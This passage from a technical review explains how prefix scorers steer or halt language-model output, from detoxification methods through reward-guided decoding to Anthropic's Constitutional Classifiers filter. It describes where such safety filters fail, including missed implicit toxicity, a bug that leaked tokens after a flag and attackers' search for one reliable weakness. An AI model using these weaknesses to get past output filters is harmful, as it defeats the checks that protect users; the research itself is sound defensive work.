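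Welbl and colleagues also found two problems with grading 20-token fragments. A fragment may be too short for anyone to judge, and human and automatic ratings tended to agree better on longer texts. The cut may also fall inside a word. A text that stops after the first three letters of "assistant" appears to end in an insult. A filter that checks every token encounters such partial words all the time, because tokens are often pieces of words.

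Human ratings have limits too. Welbl and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 among their raters, which they call fair, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters may also share the prejudices of the people who labelled the training data.

### Dialects and mentions of minorities

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues examined how those labels affect the steered text. They took harmless tweets in African-American English, matching versions in the English that white Americans typically write, and tweets mentioning minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They measured how improbable each kind of tweet became under detoxified versions of GPT-2. PPLM multiplied the perplexity of the tweets in white Americans' English by 2.1 and that of the tweets mentioning minorities by 4.3.

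Stronger steering widened the gap. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and with the strongest steering tested, it was almost 400 times as high. GeDi's usual exponent of 30 made perplexities nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison. These figures measure how well the steered model predicts existing tweets, and a method can do very badly on that measure and still write passable text.

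Xu and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of plain GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and quality fell further after prompts in African-American English. The workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often after those prompts as after white-aligned ones. Some of the overall loss in quality probably came from training the classifiers on website comments rather than tweets.

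They trace the bias to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse targets minorities, so the names of those groups become associated with toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found a related distortion in the grader, Perspective. It gave their unmodified model a toxicity probability of 72 per cent after tweets in African-American English, compared with 59 per cent after white-aligned tweets. Human raters found almost no difference (0.11 against 0.10 on average).

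When a scorer with such a bias steers generation, the model avoids a subject or continues a dialect badly. In a filter that halts output, the same scorer would cut off harmless answers, and more often for the people the bias affects.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA*, link the damage from detoxification to labels that cover a whole text. A scorer trained on such labels treats every token of a toxic comment as toxic, so it lowers the probability of "bad" as well as "stupid" and moves the output away from topics and moods common in abusive comments. GPT-2 steered by GeDi wrote "i feel i am not a saint" when asked for a tweet expressing anger.

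Their remedy, Gated Toxicity Avoidance, leaves the base model alone most of the time. When the model proposes a token, a separate toxicity classifier, the gate, reads the text with that token added. If the gate's toxicity estimate is above a threshold, the steering method chooses the token, and otherwise the proposed token stands. As a formula,

P(next token) ∝ P_base(next token) × P(non-toxic | prefix + next token)^g

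where g is 1 if the gate fires and 0 if it doesn't.

Kim and Cho had a small GPT-2 write 13,000 short texts on 13 topics. Perspective rated 1.85 per cent of them toxic, or about 240. DExperts reduced this to 0.05 per cent, about six texts, but the share of texts on the right topic fell from 71.7 to 62.9 per cent and perplexity rose from 7.9 to 43.9. Adding the gate to DExperts kept toxicity equally low, raised the share on topic to 71.0 per cent and returned perplexity to 7.9. Human judges found a similar pattern for GeDi with a larger GPT-2. They rated 1.15 per cent of its texts toxic with or without the gate, and the gate raised the share on topic from 65.8 to 75.8 per cent. For DisCup, which steers with a trained prompt, the gate increased the share of toxic texts from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent.

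The gate also saved time. Generating 100 texts of 100 tokens took 99 seconds without steering, 960 with DExperts and 210 with gated DExperts. The extra 111 seconds would be enough to run DExperts on only about 13 per cent of the tokens, even if the gate itself took no time. Steering the other tokens apparently did little for safety.

*GTA* used a threshold of 0.005, so the gate fired whenever the estimated chance of toxicity exceeded half a per cent. A threshold that low is workable for steering but not for a filter that halts generation. If such a filter fired by mistake on 1 per cent of tokens, with each error independent of the others, it would stop 63 per cent of harmless 100-token answers.

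Gating is still in use. *GAPS* (2026) applies it to methods that, like PPLM, edit a model's internal state, and tests them on newer models from Google and Alibaba. At any given level of toxicity, adding gates left perplexity the same or lower. The gates also preserved more of the Google model's general knowledge but made little difference to the Alibaba model's.

### How much toxicity is in single words

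A gate that reacts to the text so far works well if toxicity appears suddenly, in a word or two, as it mostly does in the data behind these tests. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes 8,629 comments in which people marked the toxic passages. The comments average 35 words and the marked passages 2.29. Only 6 per cent of the comments have no marked passage. According to *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), the comments come from Civil Comments, the collection on which Xu and colleagues and Deng and Raffel trained their scorers. In a newer collection, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), the median passage is a single word, although annotators marked the entire sentence in a third of cases.

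Gehman and colleagues had found that banning a list of words removed little toxicity. This is consistent with the marked passages, because the words annotators mark include "kill" and "black", which a list can't ban without also blocking harmless text. A scorer has to take the nearby words into account, but it seldom needs the end of the text.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a scorer can do well on RealToxicityPrompts without much understanding of the text. Its classifier gives each token its own weight and combines the weights, so it cannot represent an insult that arises only from the combination of words. Together with a more careful calculation of how the text may continue, this classifier detoxified text better than GeDi and FUDGE, which use more complex ones. The benchmark's 20-token limit also excludes harm that builds up over several paragraphs.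 Success on it is therefore weak evidence that a scorer could foresee dangerous instructions.

Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, point out that an expression can be toxic even when none of its words is. Classifiers often miss such text. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, report that Perspective missed 14 per cent of openly offensive tweets, but between 72 and 77 per cent of the toxic texts in three collections where the hostility is often only implied. A classifier based on GPT-3 missed 9 to 26 per cent of the same texts, so a better command of language helps a great deal. Better training examples also help. *ToxiGen* (2022), one of the three collections, contains over 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, and further training on them improved existing classifiers on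 three sets of human-written text.

Perspective had the complete texts in front of it when it missed them, so the misses are not a matter of judging too early.

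## 2022 to 2024: value functions, and whole-text judges applied to fragments

Most earlier prefix scorers predicted a label, such as toxic or formal. Chatbot developers often grade a finished answer with a number, called a reward, instead of a label. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to earn rewards through a series of choices, the value of a prefix is the average reward of the finished texts that the base model would write from it. A value function returns this average for any prefix.

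If a safe text earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe text earns 0, the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished text will be safe. The probabilities in the three-token FUDGE example were therefore already values. They were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 after tokens A, B and C, and 0.53 before a token was chosen.

### Reward against drift

Mudgal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built their steering method, Controlled Decoding, on this idea and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. A program that always picked the token with the highest value would earn a lot of reward, but its text would soon stop resembling what the base model writes, and the model's fluency and knowledge could suffer. They therefore set the reward against the drift from the base model:

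objective = λ × (average value after the next token − value before it) − drift

The drift is the KL divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the old ones. λ is the strength of the steering and is unrelated to the λ in GeDi's loss. The base model scores zero because it doesn't drift and the value before a token is the average of the values after it.

Written out as a sum over all candidate tokens, the objective becomes

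objective = Σ P_new × log [P_base × e^(λ × (V_after − V_before)) / P_new]

Apart from a constant, this is minus the KL divergence between P_new and the distribution proportional to P_base × e^(λ × V_after). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best choice is therefore

P(next token) ∝ P_base(next token) × e^(λ × V(prefix + next token))

With a strength of 2, the example works out as follows.

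| Token | Base probability | Value | e^(2 × value) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

The average value rises from 0.53 to 0.73 and the drift is 0.18, so the objective is about 0.21. Always choosing B would raise the value to 0.9, but it would also raise the drift to 1.20 and lower the objective to −0.46, which is worse than not steering.

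### Why this is not FUDGE's rule

FUDGE's probabilities for the same example were 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30, which are close to Controlled Decoding's only because of the strength chosen here. FUDGE multiplies each candidate's base probability by its chance of a harmless ending, so its results depend on the ratios between those chances, while Controlled Decoding uses the value as an exponent, so its results depend on the differences. If the three chances were 0.002, 0.009 and 0.008, FUDGE's probabilities would stay the same, but Controlled Decoding at strength 2 would leave the base probabilities almost unchanged because the differences are tiny.

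Errors in the scores also affect the two methods differently. If a scorer halves every chance, FUDGE's probabilities stay the same, but in Controlled Decoding the effect is to halve the strength, and the new probabilities become 0.34, 0.41 and 0.25. Adding the same amount to every score changes FUDGE's probabilities but not Controlled Decoding's. Controlled Decoding also never rules a token out. At strength 2, it gives a token certain to end badly about a seventh of the weight of one certain to end well, while FUDGE gives such a token no weight.

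Controlled Decoding and FUDGE weight tokens differently even when the reward is a logarithm, such as Mudgal and colleagues' example, the log of a classifier's probability that the finished answer is safe. With λ = 1, Controlled Decoding's exponential doesn't simply undo the logarithm, because the value is an average of logs, while FUDGE uses an average of probabilities. Suppose a token leads equally often to an ending that the classifier rates 0.9 and to one that it rates 0.1. FUDGE multiplies the token's probability by the average, 0.5. The average of the two logs is −1.20, so Controlled Decoding multiplies by e^(−1.20), or 0.3. The average of the logs is never higher than the log of the average, and the gap grows with the spread. If the worse ending were rated 0.0001, FUDGE's factor would still be 0.45, but Controlled Decoding's would fall below 0.01. With this reward, Controlled Decoding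 is therefore more cautious than FUDGE about tokens that occasionally lead to a very unsafe answer.

The value is also calculated as if the base model will finish the text unaided, although the program will keep steering it. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, which balances reward against drift one token at a time, is more restrictive than the usual one, which balances them over the whole text. The usual objective would weight each token by the average of e^(λ × reward) over all endings. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of average in the running sums of two language models.

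### Two ways to learn a value function

Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers in two ways. They call the first CD-FUDGE, and it is final-label training with a number as the label. The base model writes complete texts, each text gets its reward, and the scorer learns to predict that reward from every prefix:

loss = ½ × Σ (V(prefix) − final reward)²

The second method, CD-Q, relies on the averaging identity that NADO also uses, which reinforcement learning calls the Bellman equation:

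V(prefix) = Σ P_base(token) × V(prefix + token)

At the end of the text, the value is the reward. During training, the program computes the right-hand side from the scorer's current outputs, treats the result as fixed, and moves the score on the left towards it.

In the example, the Bellman target for the prefix is 0.53. The final-label target is 0 or 1, depending on how the sampled text ended, and averages 0.53 only over many texts. The Bellman target is therefore less noisy, but it can be badly wrong at first. Only the end of a text carries a real reward, so the scorer has to learn accurate values near the end before it can learn them near the beginning.

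The noise in final labels doesn't bias the scorer, which is the content of the theorem on FUDGE's loss. If the true value of a prefix is 0.53, the average squared error of a score V against labels of 0 and 1 is

(V − 0.53)² + 0.25

The 0.25 comes from the randomness of the endings, and no scorer can reduce it. Training therefore pushes V, on average, in the same direction as it would if the labels were the true values. Mudgal and colleagues prove this for the whole loss and conclude that the scorer converges to the true value function. Convergence requires assumptions, roughly that the loss changes smoothly and has no false minimum where training could get stuck, which are hard to guarantee for a large neural network.

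The theorem also requires training texts generated by the base model, a condition that Yang and Klein's formality scorer did not meet. CD-Q can learn from texts from any source because its training target uses the base model's probabilities, but the developer needs access to those probabilities during training.

### Choosing blocks of text

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. They tested three rewards: the length of a reply, its helpfulness and harmlessness, and the quality of a summary. They did not test toxicity separately.

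The scorer can also be used in a simpler way, without changing token probabilities. The base model writes several possible next blocks of, say, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one the scorer gives the highest value, and the process repeats from there. If a block were as long as the whole answer, this would be the same as writing several answers and picking the best. With shorter blocks, the program can show text to the user after each choice instead of waiting for several full answers.

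Blockwise choice worked better than tokenwise control. For length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time with CD-Q gave about the same result as choosing among 50 complete replies, at a similar drift. For helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger language model, tokenwise control was little better than the methods that retrain the base model, while blockwise choice with either scorer was substantially better. Blockwise choice still fell short of choosing among complete replies, both on this task and on summaries.

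Mudgal and colleagues also found that larger blocks gave a better balance between reward and drift, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tried. One plausible reason is that two texts differing in a single token have nearly the same value, so the scorer's errors can easily exceed the difference. After 32 tokens, the texts have had time to diverge. A halting filter does not compare candidates, but the result still suggests that a sentence gives a scorer more useful evidence than a word does.

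The two training methods sometimes performed differently. For length, blockwise choice did much worse with CD-FUDGE than with CD-Q. When Mudgal and colleagues had both scorers predict the length of finished replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions were visibly noisier. Training on final labels may give scores that are right on average, but a program that picks the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high by chance.

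Neither scorer judged finished answers well. On 1,500 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, CD-FUDGE agreed with people's choice of the more helpful or harmless reply 62.9 per cent of the time and CD-Q 63.1 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. The reward model that supplied the scorers' training labels reached 70.9 per cent. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. The scorers were also trained on Reddit conversations, so the test replies may have been unfamiliar. These results are for complete text, and accuracy on a prefix is presumably lower still, because the scorer must also predict the rest of the reply.

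A value function describes one base model, so a new base model should in principle need a new scorer. Rashid, Wu and colleagues raise this objection to Controlled Decoding in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024). But Mudgal and colleagues used CD-Q scorers trained with PaLM 2-XXS to choose blocks for two larger models without retraining, and the results were on par with choosing among complete replies. All three models belong to the same family, so they probably finish texts in similar ways. A scorer trained on one company's chatbot might do worse on another's.

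Developers can also combine scorers for different rewards. Choosing blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. Mudgal and colleagues kept the length steady by subtracting some of the length score, though the replies then won fewer comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer can change this balance while the system is running, whereas a retrained base model has to be trained again.

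### The same rule on safety

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, tested Controlled Decoding's token rule on safety. Their scorer uses the base model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will be safe. On three prompt sets, the share of answers that another language model judged harmless rose from 84 to 90.5 per cent, from 76 to 79.5 per cent and from 86 to 88.5 per cent.

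The two smaller gains could be chance, since the standard errors are two to three percentage points. The strength in this test was only 0.2. At that setting, the formula favours a token certain to lead to a safe answer over one certain to lead to an unsafe answer by just 22 per cent. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise twice as large as the scores' usual variation, the result for the first collection was still 89 per cent, so the scorer may have contributed little even to that gain.

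Stronger steering gives the scorer more influence but also amplifies its mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no value is off by more than η, the errors can shift at most a fraction tanh(λη/2) of the probability between tokens, where λ is the steering strength. For errors of up to 0.1, the limit is 10 per cent at strength 2 and 46 per cent at strength 10. Their method replaces the exponential with a hard threshold on the value.

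### A critic for detoxification

An earlier paper, *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022), did apply a value function to toxicity. It borrows the actor-critic arrangement from reinforcement learning, in which one network acts and another, the critic, predicts how good the outcome will be. Both networks are normally trained, but here only the critic is, while the actor, GPT-2, stays frozen.

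GPT-2 completes a prompt, a classifier grades the finished text, and the critic learns to predict the grade from each prefix. Its loss adds up the errors between successive predictions, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the sum extends. At 0, the target is the critic's own prediction one token later, much as in CD-Q, one of the two methods that Mudgal and colleagues compared. At 1, if later rewards count in full, the intermediate predictions cancel and the target is the final grade, as in CD-FUDGE, the other method.

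Kim and colleagues sampled the training texts at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more common, so that the critic would see more varied text. By the condition in Mudgal and colleagues' theorem, this teaches the critic the values of a more erratic writer than the one it will steer. When steering, the program changes the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens:

P(next token) = P_base(next token) × V(prefix + next token) / V(prefix)

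This is FUDGE's rule, except that Kim and colleagues keep the divisor. They need it to keep the ten adjusted probabilities on the same scale as the probabilities of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

They tested detoxification on the 10,000 harmless openings that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
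| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Critic-Guided Decoding | 8.1% | 17.0 |

The lead over DExperts is less certain than it looks. Kim and colleagues took the other methods' toxicity figures from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, and Perspective became more lenient between 2021 and 2023, so it may have scored the critic's text more leniently. The critic was also trained on 90,000 other prompts from the same benchmark, unlike GeDi and DExperts. But human judges who compared 200 samples also found its text less toxic than that of GPT-2 or DExperts, so the improvement seems real, though not necessarily as large as reported.

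A classifier rated 90 per cent of its film reviews positive, compared with 84 per cent of GeDi's, but human judges favoured neither system overall. They chose each as more positive in 35 per cent of comparisons and called the rest equal. The classifier was the same type as the one that had supplied the critic's rewards, and was trained on the same film reviews.

### ARGS puts a whole-answer judge on fragments

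Training a value function requires sampling and grading many texts. Many chatbot developers already have a reward model trained to grade complete answers, and it will also return a number for an incomplete one. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) used such a model directly as a prefix scorer.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Its loss is

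loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where r is the model's score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for comparisons between pairs in the 1950s.

At each step, ARGS takes the base model's ten most likely tokens, appends each one to the prefix, and picks the token with the highest combined score:

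score = base model's score for the token + w × r(prefix + token)

The weight w sets how strongly the reward affects the choice of token. ARGS follows the same rule as Controlled Decoding, except that it uses the fragment's reward instead of its value and usually picks the top candidate instead of sampling.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, with the conversations from Anthropic's collection. For a prompt about how to put on a Christmas light show, the unsteered model generated three questions about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect. ARGS produced a plan with types of bulbs, power strips, timers and a test run. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over the base model's most probable text, and GPT-4 rated its answer at least as good as the base model's for 64.33 per cent of 300 prompts.

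These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the same reward model both steered the generation and measured the improvement, and GPT-4's percentage includes ties. ARGS won or tied only 54.33 per cent of comparisons with answers the base model generated by sampling each token from the 40 most likely, so with enough ties it could have lost more often than it won.

As Khanov and colleagues increased the weight w, the average reward rose and then fell, even though they graded the outputs with the same reward model that guided generation. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards. The fall makes sense if a fragment's reward is a poor forecast of the finished answer's reward, since a fragment can then score well and still lead to a low-scoring answer.

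### Can the judge score a fragment at all?

Rashid and colleagues argue that training a reward model on complete answers guarantees nothing about how it scores fragments, because the loss constrains only the scores of complete answers. A model could score every unfinished text at zero, add the entire reward at the last token, and have as low a loss as a model that scores fragments sensibly. In ARGS, such a model would influence only the choice of the last token.

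The proof shows that reward models could behave this way, but not that real ones do. A neural network that has learned to prefer polite, informative answers will probably also prefer polite, informative fragments. Rashid and colleagues also apply the argument to RAD, but Deng and Raffel trained RAD's scorer on every prefix, so the training loss does constrain its scores for fragments.

Two people looked at 40 pairs of human-written summaries and chose the more promising one in each pair. A quarter of the pairs were cut off after 25 per cent of their length, a quarter after 50 per cent, a quarter after 75 per cent, and the rest were complete. A reward model agreed with people on 50, 43 and 50 per cent of the truncated pairs, in that order, which is no better than chance, and on 80 per cent of the complete pairs.

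The theory predicts this pattern, but each percentage is based on about ten pairs, and fewer after Rashid and colleagues removed the ties. A reward model guessing at random on ten complete pairs would score 80 per cent or more about one time in 18. The test also treats people's guesses about fragments as correct, although people may not be able to tell how a summary will turn out either.

Their remedy, PARGS, continues the training on prefixes, treating the first few tokens of the preferred answer as better than those of the other. This is final-label training applied to pairs. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, σ of the difference between two prefixes' scores becomes the probability that a finished answer starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second. This probability is over answers written by the people or models that produced the data,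 so unlike a value function, it doesn't describe how the base model that PARGS steers would finish the prefixes.

Rashid and colleagues compared the methods by using a separate reward model to score their outputs on 100 prompts per task. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within the same task.

| Method | Summaries | Conversation | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
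| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 complete answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS 73 per cent of the time. The difference between the two methods was borderline for general instructions (p = 0.04) and could easily be due to chance in conversation (p = 0.46).

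ARGS did better than one would expect if its scores were arbitrary. It beat Controlled Decoding (the CD-FUDGE version with tokenwise control) on all three tasks, although that method's scorer was trained on prefixes and the reward model in ARGS was not. Some of the advantage may come from always picking the top candidate, since the other methods in the table pick by sampling. But PARGS scored 2.06 on summaries when it also picked the top candidate, about half a point more than ARGS, and its training on prefixes probably explains the gap.

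On two of the three tasks, choosing among ten complete answers beat all the prefix methods by a wide margin, but it required far more computation. Rashid and colleagues estimate that, with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model about a twentieth of its size, PARGS adds 47 per cent to the computation, while generating ten answers adds 900 per cent.

A halting filter could not use such a reward model without adjustment, even one trained on prefixes. The loss depends only on the difference in score between two prefixes of the same length that answer the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt, or of every 20-token prefix, would leave the loss unchanged. It would not affect steering either, which compares only candidates for the same position. But a score of 2 may be good for one prompt and poor for another, so a fixed threshold would not hold both to the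 same standard.

### Waiting for the end of a thought

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* that the whole-answer judge stays accurate on fragments that end where a unit of meaning ends. They accept that it scores poorly when a program cuts text after a fixed number of tokens. *TreeBoN*, a rival method from the same year, needed a different kind of score for its fixed-length pieces.

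To find those places, their method, CARDS, measures how uncertain the base model is about the next token. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase, where few words fit, and uncertain when a new one is about to begin. When the entropy, a standard measure of this uncertainty, rises above a threshold, the program treats the previous token as the end of a segment. The reward model then scores the whole text so far, and the program accepts the new segment with probability

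e^((reward − required reward) / 0.7)

or with certainty if the reward meets the requirement. A segment that falls 0.7 short has a 37 per cent chance. If the program rejects a segment, the base model writes another one from the same point.

CARDS took 76 minutes to generate 100 answers of up to 128 tokens with LLaMA-7B, while token-by-token scoring in the style of ARGS took 239 minutes. ARGS ran the reward model 5,120 times per answer (40 candidates for each of 128 tokens), and CARDS ran it about 39 times. GPT-4 rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and the averages were 5.26 for the unsteered model, 5.82 for ARGS and 6.28 for CARDS.

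With a second base model, Mistral-7B, the results depended heavily on the grader. The reward model used for steering gave unsteered answers an average score of 5.05, compared with 8.85 for ARGS and 12.49 for CARDS. When Li, Wang and colleagues graded the same systems with the reward model from their LLaMA experiments, unsteered answers scored 6.05, ARGS only 2.05 and CARDS 6.14. Scores from GPT-4 still rose modestly, from 7.05 for unsteered answers to 7.57 for ARGS and 7.65 for CARDS. Much of the gain in reward therefore seems specific to the reward model used for steering.

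The results on safety were weak. Li, Wang and colleagues gave the systems harmful requests from two collections and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers complied.

| Method | LLaMA, AdvBench | LLaMA, SafeRLHF | Mistral, AdvBench | Mistral, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 100% | 96% | 71% | 85% |
| ARGS | 96% | 94% | 67% | 90% |
| CARDS | 93% | 91% | 63% | 82% |

CARDS lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 3 to 8 percentage points, and ARGS raised it in one case. The reward model may have detected harm too poorly, or the base model's candidates may rarely have included a refusal. ARGS is still commonly used for comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it as the token-level baseline, including on two safety benchmarks.

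How segment boundaries are chosen seems to matter little. When Li, Wang and colleagues ended each segment at a full stop, GPT-4's rating for Mistral-7B rose slightly, from 7.66 to 7.80, although the base model ran about 55 per cent more often. Holtzman and colleagues had made the same choice in 2018, when their contradiction scorer ran only at the end of each sentence.

Li, Wang and colleagues find a strong correlation between the rewards of segments and of finished answers. They conclude that a reward model approximates the value function at these boundaries, so there is no need to train a separate value function. Some of the correlation is inevitable, because a prefix that lacks only its last segment is nearly the same text as the full answer. The claim also doesn't hold literally in their own data, where longer prefixes earn higher rewards on average, so a typical prefix scores below the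 answer it leads to. A true value function has no such trend, because the value of a prefix is by definition the average reward of the finished answers that can follow from it.

Because reward scores tend to rise as an answer grows, CARDS raises the reward it requires along with the answer's length. A halting filter that applied one fixed threshold to these scores would be strictest at the start of an answer, when it has the least evidence. The mismatch between training on complete answers and scoring partial ones recurred when developers built safety filters that read an answer as it appears.

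## 2025: Constitutional Classifiers use a prefix score to stop the output

ARGS scored fragments with a model trained only on complete answers. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a safety filter that avoids this mismatch by training its scorer on every prefix of an answer. The filter is meant to keep a chatbot from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. After each token, the scorer estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the filter stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

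This scorer, the output classifier, evaluates only the answer so far, without the user's request. It works alongside an input classifier, which evaluates the complete request.

Both classifiers learn mostly from artificial examples. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For instance, the rules permit explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers to match the rules, and other programs translated and rephrased them. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

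### A forecast of harm at every token

The output classifier is a language model with one extra layer, called a linear value head. At each token, the model computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The value head multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Like the scorer in Deng and Raffel's RAD, the model reuses its earlier computations and processes only the newest token at each step.

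For a training text of T tokens with label y (1 if the whole text is harmful, 0 if it is harmless), the loss is

loss = λ × next-token loss + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | first k tokens)), summed over k = 1 … T

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. For a score p, it equals −log p if the text is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. On a prefix of a harmless text, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.1.

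FUDGE's classifier minimises essentially the same sum:

loss = Σ BCE(y, p(attribute | first k tokens))

If the attribute is harm, this is the second term of the loss used by Sharma and colleagues. Both methods use final-label training, so their scorers predict how the training texts end. But the harmful training texts came from a model without safety training, while the filter scores the output of a safety-trained chatbot. The score is therefore not the chatbot's own value function. If the chatbot often avoids harmful content after a suspicious opening, the score will tend to be too high for those openings.

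The next-token term keeps training the classifier as a language model while it learns to classify. Sharma and colleagues adopted it from the 2018 paper on the first GPT to guard against overfitting. GeDi's loss also combined the two objectives, but GeDi needed good token probabilities because it computed its score from them.

Constitutional Classifiers also tested fine-tuning a language model to answer, in words, whether a text is harmful. This was more accurate than the value head for both classifiers, though the difference was smaller for the output classifier. The input classifier uses this design, but the output classifier uses the value head because it made token-by-token scoring simpler to build.

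### Training for a stop that cannot be undone

Once the filter has stopped an answer, a lower score at a later token can't restart it. The loss above doesn't account for this. It penalises a false alarm at token 50 once, then rewards a low score at token 60, even though the user would never have seen that token.

Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from the score at each token to the running maximum, the highest score so far. Suppose a four-token text gets scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Its running maximum is then 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Without the next-token term, the two versions of the loss are as follows.

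| Score used in the loss | Text is harmless | Text is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Score at each token | 2.04 | 6.44 |
| Running maximum | 4.93 | 2.97 |

The running maximum increases the penalty for a false alarm, which counts again at every later token, and reduces the penalty for a correct alarm, because low scores after it no longer matter. Both changes match how the filter works in use.

The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token learns anything. In the example, the losses at tokens 2, 3 and 4 all adjust the score at token 2, and the scores of 0.2 and 0.1 get no correction. Sharma and colleagues found that this could make training unstable, so they blended the two versions:

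p(harmful | first k tokens) = (1 − ω) × sₖ + ω × max(s₁ … sₖ)

Here sₖ is the value head's score at token k. The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the last token in the example has a blended score of 0.45. "Constitutional Classifiers" reports that using the running maximum improved performance.

With a running maximum, the score is also no longer the chance of a harmful ending. In the three-token example used for FUDGE, that chance is 0.47 before the next token, and then 0.8 after A, 0.1 after B or 0.2 after C. With enough data, training on the score at each token would produce these numbers. But a running maximum can't fall from 0.47 to 0.1, so a starting score of 0.47 would increase the loss on every text that continued with B or C. If training covered only these two positions, the loss would be lowest with a starting score of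 0.36, and with more tokens to follow, the best starting score would be lower still. Training therefore keeps the score low until the evidence is strong, which is useful in an alarm.

An alarm is also final in later filters. The verdict in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) is "latched", so an answer stays marked unsafe once it has triggered the filter. The tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) count an answer as unsafe if a filter fires at any point.

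### What halting demands of a scorer

Suppose a filter in the three-token example stops the text when the predicted chance of harm reaches 0.7. The opening scores 0.47, so the filter lets it pass and stops the text only if the base model draws A, which happens half the time. Out of 100 answers, it stops 50, of which 40 would have been harmful and 10 harmless. Another 7 harmful answers get through after B or C, assuming the filter does not stop them later.

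If FUDGE steered only this one choice, it would reduce the harmful endings from 47 to 26 in 100. The filter reduces them to 7, but it leaves half of the users with an unfinished answer, while FUDGE would give all of them a complete one.

Halting also depends on the absolute level of the scores. Suppose the scorer gives half the true chance of harm for every token. A then scores 0.4, so the filter never stops the output. Steering with the same faulty scores would still partly work. The estimated chances of a harmless ending would be 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9, and FUDGE's rule would lower A's probability from 0.5 to 0.39, whereas correct scores would lower it to 0.19.

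A filter scores only one token per step, where FUDGE scored up to 200, so it can use a much larger scorer. In the first version of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. Running a scorer of that size on 200 candidates per token would hardly be practical. A filter also needs a larger scorer's better understanding, because it can't correct a mistake at a later step as a steering program can.

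The program also has to act on the score immediately. During testing, one report seemed to show a complete bypass of the first version. The cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output as harmful.

Most detoxification tests used openings from ordinary web text. GPT-2 continued them abusively, but nobody had written them to provoke it or to fool GeDi or DExperts. PPLM was also tested on adversarial triggers, but these were designed to attack GPT-2, not PPLM's classifier. Constitutional Classifiers also have to withstand people who search for text that the scorer gets wrong. Average accuracy on typical text is a poor measure of that resistance, because an attacker needs only one reliable weakness.

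### The prototype and the improved system

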